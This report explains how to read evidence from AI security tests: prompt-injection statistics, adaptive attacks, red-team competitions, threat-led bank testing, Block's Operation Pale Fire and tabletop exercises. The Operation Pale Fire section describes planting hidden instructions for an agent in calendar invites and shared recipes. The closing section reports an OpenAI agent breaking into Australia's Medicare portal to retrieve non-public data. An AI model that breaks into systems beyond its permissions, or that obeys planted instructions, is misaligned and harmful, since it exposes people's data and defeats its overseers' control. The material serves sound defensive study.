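But attackers can send a lot of email. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, the consultants would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

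The bound also applies only to the setting tested. VentureBeat gives an example from the system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes, which would put the upper bound on the success rate at 1.5%. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

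The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. Suppose the 200 emails are ten ideas in twenty wordings each. If the wording makes no difference, the consultants have made only ten attempts, and the exact upper bound is about 26%. Automated tools are prone to this kind of repetition, as Zorz warned. In the experiment behind that warning, one attack tool produced 7,132 working attacks and another 4,282. The researchers trained copies of a small model on each collection, then attacked them in new ways. In the worst case, the new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy. The numbers are small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

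Differences between targets, which probably lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's figure for 15 attempts, have a larger effect as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in a hundred. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%.

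### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who learns from each failure violates the assumption more seriously. Under the rule of three, the 201st attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but a person who has watched 200 emails fail knows something about why they failed and writes the next one accordingly.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference this makes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output). The defences added instructions to the prompt, retrained the model, filtered its input or output, or relied on a secret that the attacker wasn't supposed to know. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic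 attack program.

Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence. They used automated searches that scored each attempt and improved on the best ones, and ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one retrained model, 96% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 2% of a standard set. The most resistant of four filters let attacks through in 71% of cases.

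In 80 test cases, the standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini without any added defence, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3.8% on the success rate of a single attempt with that attack. The adaptive search, which had up to 800 attempts per case, broke 75% of the cases, typically after about 58 tries. The two figures measure different things, but a client who reads "no successful attacks" wants to know about the second.

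Human contestants did better than the automated search. The search succeeded against 69% of the 29 combinations of model, defence and task that both attempted, and at least one contestant succeeded against each. The comparison favours the contestants, because up to several hundred people attacked each combination while the search ran once.

The study is a limited guide to Fernhill's risk. The team tested whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take, and assumed plenty of computing power. The search also had access to a filter's confidence score, which Fernhill would be unlikely to give a stranger. But the contestants still got through with much less information.

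The team also left out defences in which the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, an attack on such an agent was bound to fail because the text could not change what the agent did. This design restricts what an agent can be used for, but a clean result for it means much more because the reason for the result is known and doesn't depend on the testers' skill.

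Nasr and colleagues write that "empirical evaluations cannot prove that a defense is robust". They think support for a defence comes from an evaluator trying as hard as possible to break it and failing. On this view, the number of failed attempts matters less than who made them and what they knew. Willison's example of 6,000 failed attempts on one assistant would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, but only for further attempts by similar people.

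### The agent competitions

Large public competitions imitate an adaptive attacker better than any two consultants can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, trying to make each agent break a stated rule, for example by showing one patient another patient's medical records.

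The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every scenario. Attacks hidden in outside material, such as a document or a log file, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably harder to break.

The organisers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. Most models broke the rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. These attacks had all worked before, so an attacker starting from nothing would need more attempts. Attackers seldom do, though, because they can copy from each other and practise on another company's model.

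In the 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for each model. Growth didn't slow, as it would have if the contestants had been running out of ideas, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successes. For some models, successes also rose sharply when somebody found an attack that worked in many scenarios. The most widely useful attack, in 63 nearly identical versions, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 versions came from one contestant, so a test without that person might have found far fewer successful attacks.

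The same competition also produced a nearly clean result. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and none succeeded in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. That is an average of more than 300 attempts per scenario, by people who had money at stake and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A clean result like this is better evidence than 300 failures from an automated tool, although the contestants could choose their targets and may have given up early on the hard ones.

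Models have improved a great deal on the older benchmark. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's failure rate across 19 scenarios in April 2026 was 0.1% for one attempt and still near zero for a hundred. This is real progress, but the benchmark is based on attacks from early 2025, and developers have had a year to prepare for similar ones.

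The experiment in Zorz's article found a gap between old and new attacks even after special training. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because they were weak spots, which explains part of the gap.

People will probably keep finding new attacks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for new ways to break AI agents.

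### How a clean result ages

A clean report describes the system as it was during the test. Suppose each month's changes at Fernhill have a 2% chance of introducing a new serious flaw. After ten months, the chance that the system has a serious flaw has risen from 14.6% to about 30%, the same as before the test. The risk returns to that level sooner at a company that changes its software faster. *Vulnerability Forecasting* raises the same problem for the overlap method, which works for a fixed body of code and becomes less useful as developers rewrite it.

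The Gazette's *Penetration testing* recommends a test every year and after any major version change. The British government's guide, *Penetration testing* (2016), advises teams to test frequently while they build a service. It's hard to say which changes to an AI agent are major. If Fernhill added one sentence to the system prompt, or let the agent issue gift cards, the agent that customers write to would no longer be the one that withstood the consultants' 200 emails. When a company rents its model, the developer can also change the agent by replacing the model.

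A newer model isn't always safer. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models did. Although this wasn't a prompt injection test, the result is a reason to repeat the old tests after an upgrade. Repeating them takes little work if the consultants kept their emails and a record of the settings.

A result can go out of date even if Fernhill changes nothing, because attackers learn from other targets. In the 2026 competition, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. If someone discovers an attack on another company's assistant next spring, it may work on Fernhill's agent at the first attempt.

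### When a clean test is enough

Defenders can reply that hardly anyone will attack Fernhill with the persistence of a research team. Most thieves want easy money and will move on if their first few attempts fail. According to a guide from the security company Cybertzar, a well-scoped penetration test can give confidence that the tested controls follow good practice, with "no common or publicly known vulnerabilities" in the tested components at the time. Even this modest assurance is valuable. CodeWall got into McKinsey's Lilli in only two hours, using unprotected endpoints and an SQL injection. A clean result from a competent web test would have made an attack like that very unlikely.

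Defences that fail against a determined attacker can still make the attack harder. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the search typically needed 13 tries to break Gemini 2.5 Pro without a filter. With the most resistant filter, it typically needed 46 and failed in 29% of cases. That filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from about 74% to 39%. Sending 46 emails costs almost nothing, but Fernhill's security team gets an alert when several refund requests fail in a row, so a thief who needs 46 attempts is more likely to be noticed than one who needs 13.

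AI developers also describe how hard their defences are to break. Anthropic concluded from its tests of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that breaking their cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

A clean test is enough when the likely attackers have small budgets and easier targets elsewhere, and when the company can survive an occasional successful attack. Fernhill's refund agent nearly meets these conditions. A successful attack email costs the company $200, the money goes back to the card that paid, and the refund log records what happened. Fernhill still needs a daily limit and a cap on store credit. With both in place, a clean test, repeated after each change, would be a reasonable basis for keeping the agent running.

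A clean test isn't enough to show that the model's weights are safe. A thief has to succeed only once, and Fernhill can't undo the theft. The people most likely to try may have a year and a large staff, while the consultants had three weeks. If the consultants found no way to reach the weight servers, there is probably no quick route, but Fernhill still doesn't know whether anybody would notice an intruder who took a slower one.

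## What does a simulated attack show that a penetration test does not?

A penetration test looks for weaknesses, while a simulated attack tests whether a particular attacker could reach a particular goal before the defenders stopped them. The red team can ignore most weaknesses because it needs only one route to the goal. Even if the attacker gets in, the defenders can still do well if they detect and stop the intrusion in time.

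If Fernhill's consultants found a flaw that leads to the weight servers, their report would look the same whether the security team would catch an intruder there in ten minutes or never. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025), which sets out how large financial firms carry out threat-led tests, describes conventional penetration tests as detailed and useful but often limited to a single system. They don't assess a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and processes.

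### A CBEST assessment

British regulators have run threat-led tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST, which covers banks, insurers and the companies that operate financial infrastructure. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participating firms, divides the work into four phases, which together take nine to twelve months on average.

Initiation takes about six weeks. The regulator and the firm agree on which business services the test will cover, which systems support them, and whether the testers should try to read data, alter it or interrupt the service. The firm hires two accredited companies, one to research likely attackers and one to attack. It also forms a control group of a few senior people, who manage the test and are the only staff who know about it. They use a code name for the project and can halt it at any time.

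Over the next ten weeks or so, the intelligence company studies the firm as an attacker would. It collects what the firm has published or leaked, works out who might plausibly attack it, and writes scenarios modelled on real attacks. Each scenario has goals for the testers to reach, which the guide calls flags. If the researchers find a serious hole, they have to tell the control group immediately. The firm may close the hole, and the testers can then act as if it were still open, so they don't lose a route a real attacker would have had.

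The testing phase lasts about 14 weeks, including planning and review. The testers attack the firm's live systems, unless the law or ethics rules that out, and usually report to the control group and the regulator every week. Because a real attacker might prepare for months, the control group can give testers who are making slow progress a "leg-up", such as a working account. The testers' report has to mention any leg-up, and readers should look for it, because a red team that reached the payment system with a password from the control group has not shown whether it could have stolen one.

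When the attack is over, the testers interview the firm's security staff and score how well the staff detected and responded to it. The testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and money.

In the closure phase, which takes about four weeks, the firm writes a remediation plan and the regulator comments on it. The exercise has no pass or fail result. The regulator then follows the repairs for six to twelve months, sometimes longer.

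### The European versions

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes a similar test. The European Commission copied its method for the tests required under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Under both, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The DORA rules require at least three scenarios, one of which may involve a threat that nobody has seen yet. The bank considers one test every three years normal because of the cost.

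The main difference comes after the attack, when the defenders learn that it was a test and write a report of their own. For each step the red team took, they list what they detected and the log entries that show it. The two sides then replay the attack together and try variations on it. This is called purple teaming because it mixes the red team with the defending "blue team". CBEST instead assesses detection through interviews and scores. The step-by-step comparison seems more useful to me as evidence, because a defender who remembers noticing something has to produce the log entry.

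### What CBEST found in 2025

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, and several of the weaknesses it describes are very basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling, and some firms didn't separate their development systems from the ones customers relied on. An AI company could easily make that last mistake, because its researchers need to work with the same models it sells.

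Firms with poorly tuned monitoring were also less able to spot an attack early. Some had trouble detecting data leaving the network. Where firms didn't inspect traffic properly, attackers could disguise their activity as normal business or connect out from unmonitored devices.

The same firms had assessed their own threat-intelligence work and scored themselves above their targets in every area. The two results don't contradict each other, because threat intelligence and detection are different skills, but they are a reason to be careful with self-assessment.

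The Bank counts 469 successful tactics across the 13 assessments, about 36 per firm. It doesn't give the number that failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate, and it publishes no detection or containment times. The findings are good evidence of which weaknesses recur in large, closely supervised firms, but another company can't use them to estimate how quickly it would catch an intruder.

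### ATT&CK and ATLAS

The Bank of England's 2025 summary was the first to sort the testers' methods by ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. ATT&CK distinguishes tactics, which are an attacker's aims, such as "credential access", from techniques, which are ways to achieve them, such as searching shared folders for passwords. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques in the October 2026 edition for company networks. Since there are only 15 tactics, the Bank's figure of 469 must include many repeated uses of the same ones.

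Each technique has an identifier, so a red team can list in its plan exactly which techniques it will imitate, and the defenders can look up what traces each one should leave.

MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, *ATLAS* (2026), includes some tactics with no real equivalent on an office network. One is "AI Model Access", which covers an attacker's attempts to get some level of access to a model. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, many of them about agents and language models. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which should help a red team that wants to imitate what criminals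 already do.

A red team attacking Fernhill would need both catalogues. ATLAS covers the hostile email, but an intruder who wanted the weights would spend most of the campaign on stolen passwords and badly separated networks, which ATT&CK covers.

The catalogues can also show where to put an alert. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without constant human oversight, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. At Fernhill, every attempt to get money has to go through the agent's account in the payment system, so an alert there would cover even email wordings that nobody has thought of yet.

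### Breach and attack simulation

A CBEST-style test takes most of a year, but Fernhill's software may change every week. Breach and attack simulation software partly addresses this by repeatedly replaying known attack techniques to see which ones the controls block or detect. *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (2025) describes the commercial products as libraries of techniques, often labelled with ATT&CK identifiers, and scenarios built from those techniques. Atomic Red Team is a simpler tool, a collection of small, portable tests that each reproduce a single technique. *CTI-REALM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write detection rules, draws on it.

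At Fernhill, the software might try to send a dummy file from a machine near the weight servers to an address outside the company. It would record whether the firewall stopped the transfer and whether an alert reached the security team. If the alert appeared last Monday but doesn't appear this Monday, something has broken. Perhaps an update changed the format of a log and the alert rule no longer matches it. A fault like this can go unnoticed for months, because the team also sees no alerts when nothing is wrong.

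Repeating a simulated attack also shows whether a repair worked. *COHORT* (2026), a study of automated network defence, replays the same attack before and after each change to a network. Because the attacker does the same thing both times, any difference in how far the attack gets must come from the change. A human red team can't provide as clean a comparison, because it learns from its first attempt.

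These tools are less developed for AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter describe initial playbooks for prompt injection against companies' chatbots, with code that lets the user choose the model. In May 2026, MITRE was still planning to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its platform for automated attacks. Scripts for an agent also have to run many times, because a model can respond differently to the same email.

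### Four measures

Simulated attacks and replayed techniques can both produce numbers, and four of them are especially useful:

- **Share blocked:** the number of techniques that a control stopped, divided by the number attempted.
- **Share detected:** the number of techniques that somebody recognised as hostile, divided by the number attempted.
- **Time to detect:** the time from the attacker's first action until somebody recognises the attack.
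- **Time to contain:** the time from that moment until the attacker can do no more harm.

Not all companies define these measures the same way, so two figures are comparable only if they use the same definition. Some companies start timing when the attacker gets in, and some count a technique as detected even if it was only recorded in a log that nobody read.

The times matter most in relation to the attacker's progress. The defenders win if

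time to detect + time to contain < time the attacker needs to reach the goal.

Defenders who take an hour to respond can stop an intruder who needs a week to copy a set of weights, but not one who needs ten minutes to empty an account.

The share of techniques a security team detects doesn't by itself predict how likely the team is to notice a whole campaign. Suppose Fernhill's tool shows that its team detects 30% of techniques. If an attacker uses six techniques and each has an independent 30% chance of detection, the team will notice at least one of them about 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). That figure is closer to a best case than a forecast, because the chances usually aren't independent. If Fernhill doesn't collect logs from the agent's account, it will probably miss everything the attacker does through that account, and a careful attacker will look for such gaps.

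### An attack on Fernhill's agent

Suppose Fernhill hires a red team to play a thief who has only an email address. The team's goal is to get $5,000 in store credit from the customer-service agent. Only the chief executive and the head of security know about the exercise. The team uses invented customers on the live system, and Fernhill will cancel the credit afterwards.

| Time | What the red team does | How Fernhill responds |
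|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | Starts sending emails with hidden instructions | The emails reach the agent and nobody notices |
| Tuesday 10:30 | Gets the agent to request several $500 refunds | The payment system refuses them, and an alert appears at 11:00. An analyst takes it for a software fault and closes it |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Asks the agent for another customer's details | The agent's account can't open them, and no alert appears |
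| Wednesday 16:00 | Gets the agent to issue $5,000 in store credit | No control applies |
| Thursday 10:00 | Spends some of the credit | Nobody notices |
| Friday 15:00 | | A finance clerk asks about the $5,000, and the security team realises that it is an attack |
| Friday 19:30 | | The engineer who may switch off the agent does so |

Fernhill's controls blocked two of the five techniques, or 40%. Its staff recognised one, the store credit, so the detection rate was 20%. If the closed alert counted as a detection, the rate would be 40%.

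The definition matters even more for the time to detect, because the first alert appeared after 2 hours but nobody recognised the attack for 78 hours. Containment took another four and a half hours. The red team had reached its goal after 31 hours, about two days before anyone was looking for the team.

If the analyst had understood the alert on Tuesday morning and the shutdown had taken as long as it did, the agent would have been off by 15:30 that day, a full day before it issued the credit. Fernhill's alarm was therefore fast enough, but the alert didn't explain that a run of refused refunds can mean somebody is manipulating the agent.

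A penetration test would probably have revealed the missing limit on store credit sooner. It would have been much less likely to reveal the mistake with the alert, because an analyst who knows that consultants are testing the refund system will assume that any strange refund is theirs. Fernhill should fix both. I would start with the limit, because it works at any hour and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

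### Operation Pale Fire

*How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes Operation Pale Fire, a simulated attack that the payments company Block ran on its own staff through goose, an open-source AI agent it developed. Block's internal red team wanted to know how an attacker could use goose to compromise employees. Goose can run commands on an employee's laptop and read outside sources such as a calendar, so it might run a stranger's text as a command.

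In the first campaign, the red team sent employees calendar invitations with hidden instructions for the agent, goose. Google's limits allowed only about 50 invitations a day, and after about five days none had worked. Employees used goose with many different models, and instructions tuned for one model often failed on another. An update to the calendar connection also made goose miss many of the events.

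In the second campaign, the red team hid instructions in a "recipe", a ready-made goose workflow that employees can share. The team invited staff to a fake training session and walked them through running the recipe. Several requests reached the red team's server, but a typo in the hidden instructions kept the final program from running.

The third time, the red team contacted goose's developers in public and pretended to have found a bug. An employee ran the poisoned recipe while investigating, which started a program that imitated common data-stealing malware on the employee's laptop. Block's monitoring soon picked up suspicious behaviour, and the detection and response team isolated the machine.

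A penetration tester might have correctly reported that outsiders could plant instructions in an employee's calendar. The exercise showed that this route was unreliable in practice, and that telling a helpful developer a plausible story worked better. The red team could learn this only from real employees with their own settings and habits.

The exercise is weaker evidence about detection. Block writes that its team "quickly identified and contained the simulated threat" but gives no times. It mentions no alarm during the second campaign, even though the agent was already contacting the red team's server. The malware was a copy of a familiar type, so Block's monitoring may have detected it without detecting that somebody had manipulated an agent. Block makes a similar point when it concludes that it needed a better view of how agents interact with the computers they run on.

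Block changed its calendar settings so that invitations from unknown outsiders no longer appear automatically. Goose now shows users the instructions in a recipe and removes the invisible characters that the red team had used to hide its instructions. The security team also updated its response plans with steps for investigating AI agents. A penetration test would probably also have led to the calendar and Goose changes, but the new steps in the response plans came from watching the defenders at work.

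### Known techniques

Replayed attacks contain only techniques somebody has already written down. *COHORT* leaves out attackers who change their plans when they meet a defence, because a fixed attacker makes its comparisons fair. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in the tests developers had run on their own prompt-injection defences.

Researchers are trying to make the scripts less predictable. *Bounty Hunter* (2025) criticises existing tools for needing too much human help, covering too few techniques and varying their attacks too little. It presents an add-on for Caldera that plans different routes to a goal. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) uses language models to turn reports of real attacks into scripts and run them. This should shorten the delay between a new attack and a test for it, but it still depends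 on someone reporting an attack that has already happened.

A list of techniques also shows little about how skilfully an attacker combines them. Anthropic used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, and concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate attacks and no longer in technical skill. If so, a company could detect most techniques individually and still do badly against an attacker who combines them well.

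The average block and detection rates that simulation vendors publish may mislead readers, because the vendor chooses the techniques and its customers are not a random sample of companies. A low rate also helps the vendor advertise, because it sells the product that measures the problem. An 80% block rate means that the controls stopped 80% of the techniques on that vendor's list. An attacker needs only one technique from the other 20%, or one that isn't on the list.

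### Softened attacks and forewarned defenders

Human red teams can improvise, but they have to obey rules that criminals ignore. CBEST testers may get into a position from which they could destroy data, but they must stop there. According to the guide, physical attacks and attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic may fall outside the test. *Bounty Hunter* also omits sensitive actions for ethical reasons. These limits make the simulated attacker look weaker than a real one, while leg-ups given to testers have the opposite effect. Readers therefore need a list of both to interpret a result.

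A test is also less realistic if the security staff know about it, and the secret can easily get out. The Bank of England asks testing companies to report a client that tips off its security team, leaves vulnerable systems out of the scope or presses for a favourable report, presumably because some clients are tempted to do these things. At a company of Fernhill's size, secrecy is hard even with good intentions, because the head of security probably sits next to the analysts.

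### One campaign

A red team may fail because of bad luck or its own mistakes rather than the company's defences. Block's red team would have reported two failures if it had stopped after its second campaign, and a typing error caused one of them. Even if a company stops the red team in all three scenarios of a DORA test, similar attackers could still succeed up to 63% of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/3), the same 95% bound as for failed emails). That calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample of similar attacks, which they aren't. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testing companies between assessments, partly because a different team will bring different methods.

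A successful attack is more informative because it proves that a route existed, but it gives only one measurement of the time to detect. Fernhill's detection time of 78 hours depended on a clerk who checked the credits on a Friday, and the clerk might be on holiday during another attack. Replaying the refused refunds every week, without warning the analysts, would give Fernhill a range of detection times for that one alert. Only another campaign could show how the staff deal with an attack they haven't seen before.

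A simulated attack usually doesn't test the last steps of the response. Under the DORA rules, when the defenders detect the red team and start to escalate, the control team contains the escalation where necessary, because the firm might otherwise shut down a live service or call the police over an exercise. Testers can therefore measure how quickly an analyst isolates a laptop, but the exercise seldom reaches the decision to take a product offline for a weekend or to tell customers that someone has their data.

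## What can a tabletop exercise show when nobody touches the system?

In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible talk through decisions that a simulated attack seldom tests. The discussion can show whether they know who decides, whom to call and what they would need to find out first. It can't show whether the equipment they discuss works, because nobody uses it.

### Building an exercise

The planners start with objectives, and a useful objective is one the players can fail. "Practise our response to an AI incident" is too vague. "Find out whether the staff on duty on a Saturday could stop the refund agent within 30 minutes" is better, because everyone will know the answer by the end of the exercise.

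Next they write a scenario that forces the players to face that question. Earlier tests are a good source of material, because a manager can't easily dismiss an attack that a red team has already carried out. Planners can also start from a template. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) publishes one for an exercise about a compromised supplier, with blanks for the organisation's name and the date.

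The facilitator doesn't reveal the whole scenario at once. New information arrives at set times, in messages that planners call injects, and the players have to decide before they know everything. An exercise at Fernhill might run like this:

| Time since start | New information | Question for the players |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | It is ten on a Saturday night, and the agent has issued 900 refunds since six | Who may switch it off? |
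| 0:20 | The engineer on duty doesn't answer the phone | Who is next on the list, and does that person have the right password? |
| 0:50 | A subscriber reports that its own assistant, which runs on Fernhill's model, is ignoring its instructions | Is this the same problem, and should Fernhill withdraw the model from every subscriber? |
| 1:30 | It is Monday morning. Some of the agent's replies contained other customers' addresses, and a journalist has one of them | Whom does Fernhill tell today, and what does it say? |

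The facilitator can also tell the players how much their delays cost. At 900 refunds in four hours and up to $200 each, Fernhill is losing up to $45,000 an hour. If the players argue for 20 minutes about who is in charge, the facilitator can announce another 75 refunds, worth up to $15,000.

The players should include everyone who would have a say in a real incident, which at Fernhill means the support manager, the lawyer and the chief executive as well as the engineers. Observers sit apart and record how long each decision took, who claimed the right to make it, and which facts the players assumed. It helps if the players write down their answers before discussing them. If eight people name three different colleagues as the person allowed to switch off the agent, Fernhill has a problem that an open discussion might have hidden, because most players would have agreed with whoever spoke first.

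After the exercise, the planners write a report that describes what happened and lists the gaps it exposed. Each gap needs an owner and a deadline, or it will probably still be there at the next exercise.

| Gap | Repair | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one engineer may switch off the agent | Give the analyst on duty the same right | Head of security | Two weeks |
| Fernhill deletes the agent's prompts after 48 hours | Keep them for 30 days, with restricted access | Head of engineering | One month |
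| Nobody has the subscribers' emergency contacts | Collect them and check them every quarter | Support manager | Six weeks |

The deadline for the first gap is short because Fernhill already had a warning. In the simulated attack, the engineer needed four and a half hours to switch off the agent on a Friday evening.

A live drill tests whether people can do what they describe in a tabletop exercise. In the tabletop exercise, someone says that the engineer on duty would switch off the agent from the control panel. In a drill, someone phones the engineer at ten on a Saturday night and times how long it takes to switch off a test copy of the agent. The drill might reveal that the control panel only opens from the office network. The tabletop exercise is better for finding out that the chief executive expects to approve the shutdown personally but would be on a flight at the time.

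### Decisions that an AI incident adds

Much of Fernhill's scenario would suit any online shop. Four questions would be new to a team that had only dealt with ordinary intrusions.

**Who may withdraw a model?** To "switch it off", Fernhill could stop the agent, take away its refund tool, return to last month's model, or withdraw the model from everyone who uses it. Stopping the agent annoys people waiting for support. Withdrawing the model cuts off paying subscribers whose own products depend on it, so the engineer on duty shouldn't have to make that choice alone at night. An older model may be easier to fool, and the current instructions may not suit it. A good plan gives different people the right to take different steps, and allows the smallest step, removing the refund tool, without anyone's approval.

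**Which logs exist?** The refund log shows what the agent did. To work out why, investigators need everything the model read, including the email, any documents it retrieved and the system prompt in use at the time. They also need the model version and settings to try to reproduce the behaviour. Companies often have good reason to delete this material quickly, because it contains customers' private messages. An exercise can reveal that the legal department's deletion rule contradicts the security team's plan before a real incident does. A participant may also suggest asking the agent why it issued the refunds. The agent will produce a plausible explanation, but that explanation is newly generated text, not a record of what happened.

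**Who calls the model's supplier?** A company that rents its model may need the developer to check whether the model changed, search logs that only the developer has, or block an attacker's account. A general support address is unlikely to be much use at night. Fernhill is itself the supplier, so its subscribers will call Fernhill, and it may have to warn dozens of them about a weakness before it fully understands it.

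**Is it an attack or a malfunction?** A burst of wrong refunds looks much the same from outside whatever the cause.

| Possible cause | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| Somebody is sending hostile emails | The emails that led to refunds share hidden text or unusual phrases |
| An update went wrong | The refunds began soon after a change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and the emails look ordinary |
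| A thief has the password to the agent's payment account | The payment system records refunds that match no email and no action by the agent |

The players would do better to stop the refunds before settling the cause, though they will be tempted to settle it first. Suspending the agent's account in the payment system works in all three cases, and the team can then investigate without losing $45,000 an hour. Switching off the agent wouldn't stop a thief who has the password. The players can work this out in perhaps half an hour in a meeting, but few people would manage it under pressure at ten at night.

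### CISA's two exercises in 2024

The US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on an AI security incident on 13 June 2024. CISA ran it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 specialists spent four hours on a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. The participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services, Palantir and several firms that sell protection for AI systems. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada observed, as CyberScoop (2024) reported.

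According to FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, the scenario's three modules dealt with understanding an AI-related incident, deciding what information to share, and improving cooperation between companies and government. CISA kept the details private at the time but has since posted the scenario on its web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The objectives listed there include examining how companies respond to a "multistage AI incident" and finding weaknesses in industry and government response plans.

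Those are ambitious aims for one afternoon. Four hours divided among 50 people leaves less than five minutes each, even before subtracting the opening and closing speeches. In that time, participants can meet each other and check whether they use terms the same way, but they can't examine anybody's response plan in depth. The organisers' accounts suggest that they mostly did the former. Clayton Romans, then associate director of the JCDC, told FedScoop that the exercise aimed at a common vocabulary among new and experienced AI companies. In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, he described the benefit as government and companies learning whom to contact on the other side when an AI incident happens.

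The second exercise took place in September 2024 at Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to AI developers. Its scenario involved financial services. By then CISA had drafted a guide to cooperation in AI incidents, and the players tried to use it. They included companies that were building AI into critical infrastructure and companies that made the models. This was a better test than the first because the players had a specific document to work with. If a bank's security officer couldn't tell from the draft what to report or to whom, CISA could revise it.

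CISA had promised the guide by the end of 2024 and published it on 14 January 2025 as the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. CISA said the playbook drew on the two exercises and on about 150 specialists. Its main subject is information sharing, which also occupied the players in Reston. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), it guides AI providers, developers and adopters on sharing security information with CISA and its partners, and sets out kinds of information that other operators of critical infrastructure could usefully share.

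All of this sharing is voluntary. A company that follows the playbook still decides whether an incident is worth reporting and when it knows enough to report it. A case in Australia showed how long those decisions can take.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal AI agent at OpenAI broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

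| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from a health research agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team finds the incident while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, and records it internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
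| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email in a "daily sweep" of the inbox |
| 14 September | After a weekend, the team begins checking whether the vulnerability is real |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | By about this date, nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator know |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June. The time difference probably explains this, since it was still the 18th in the United States.

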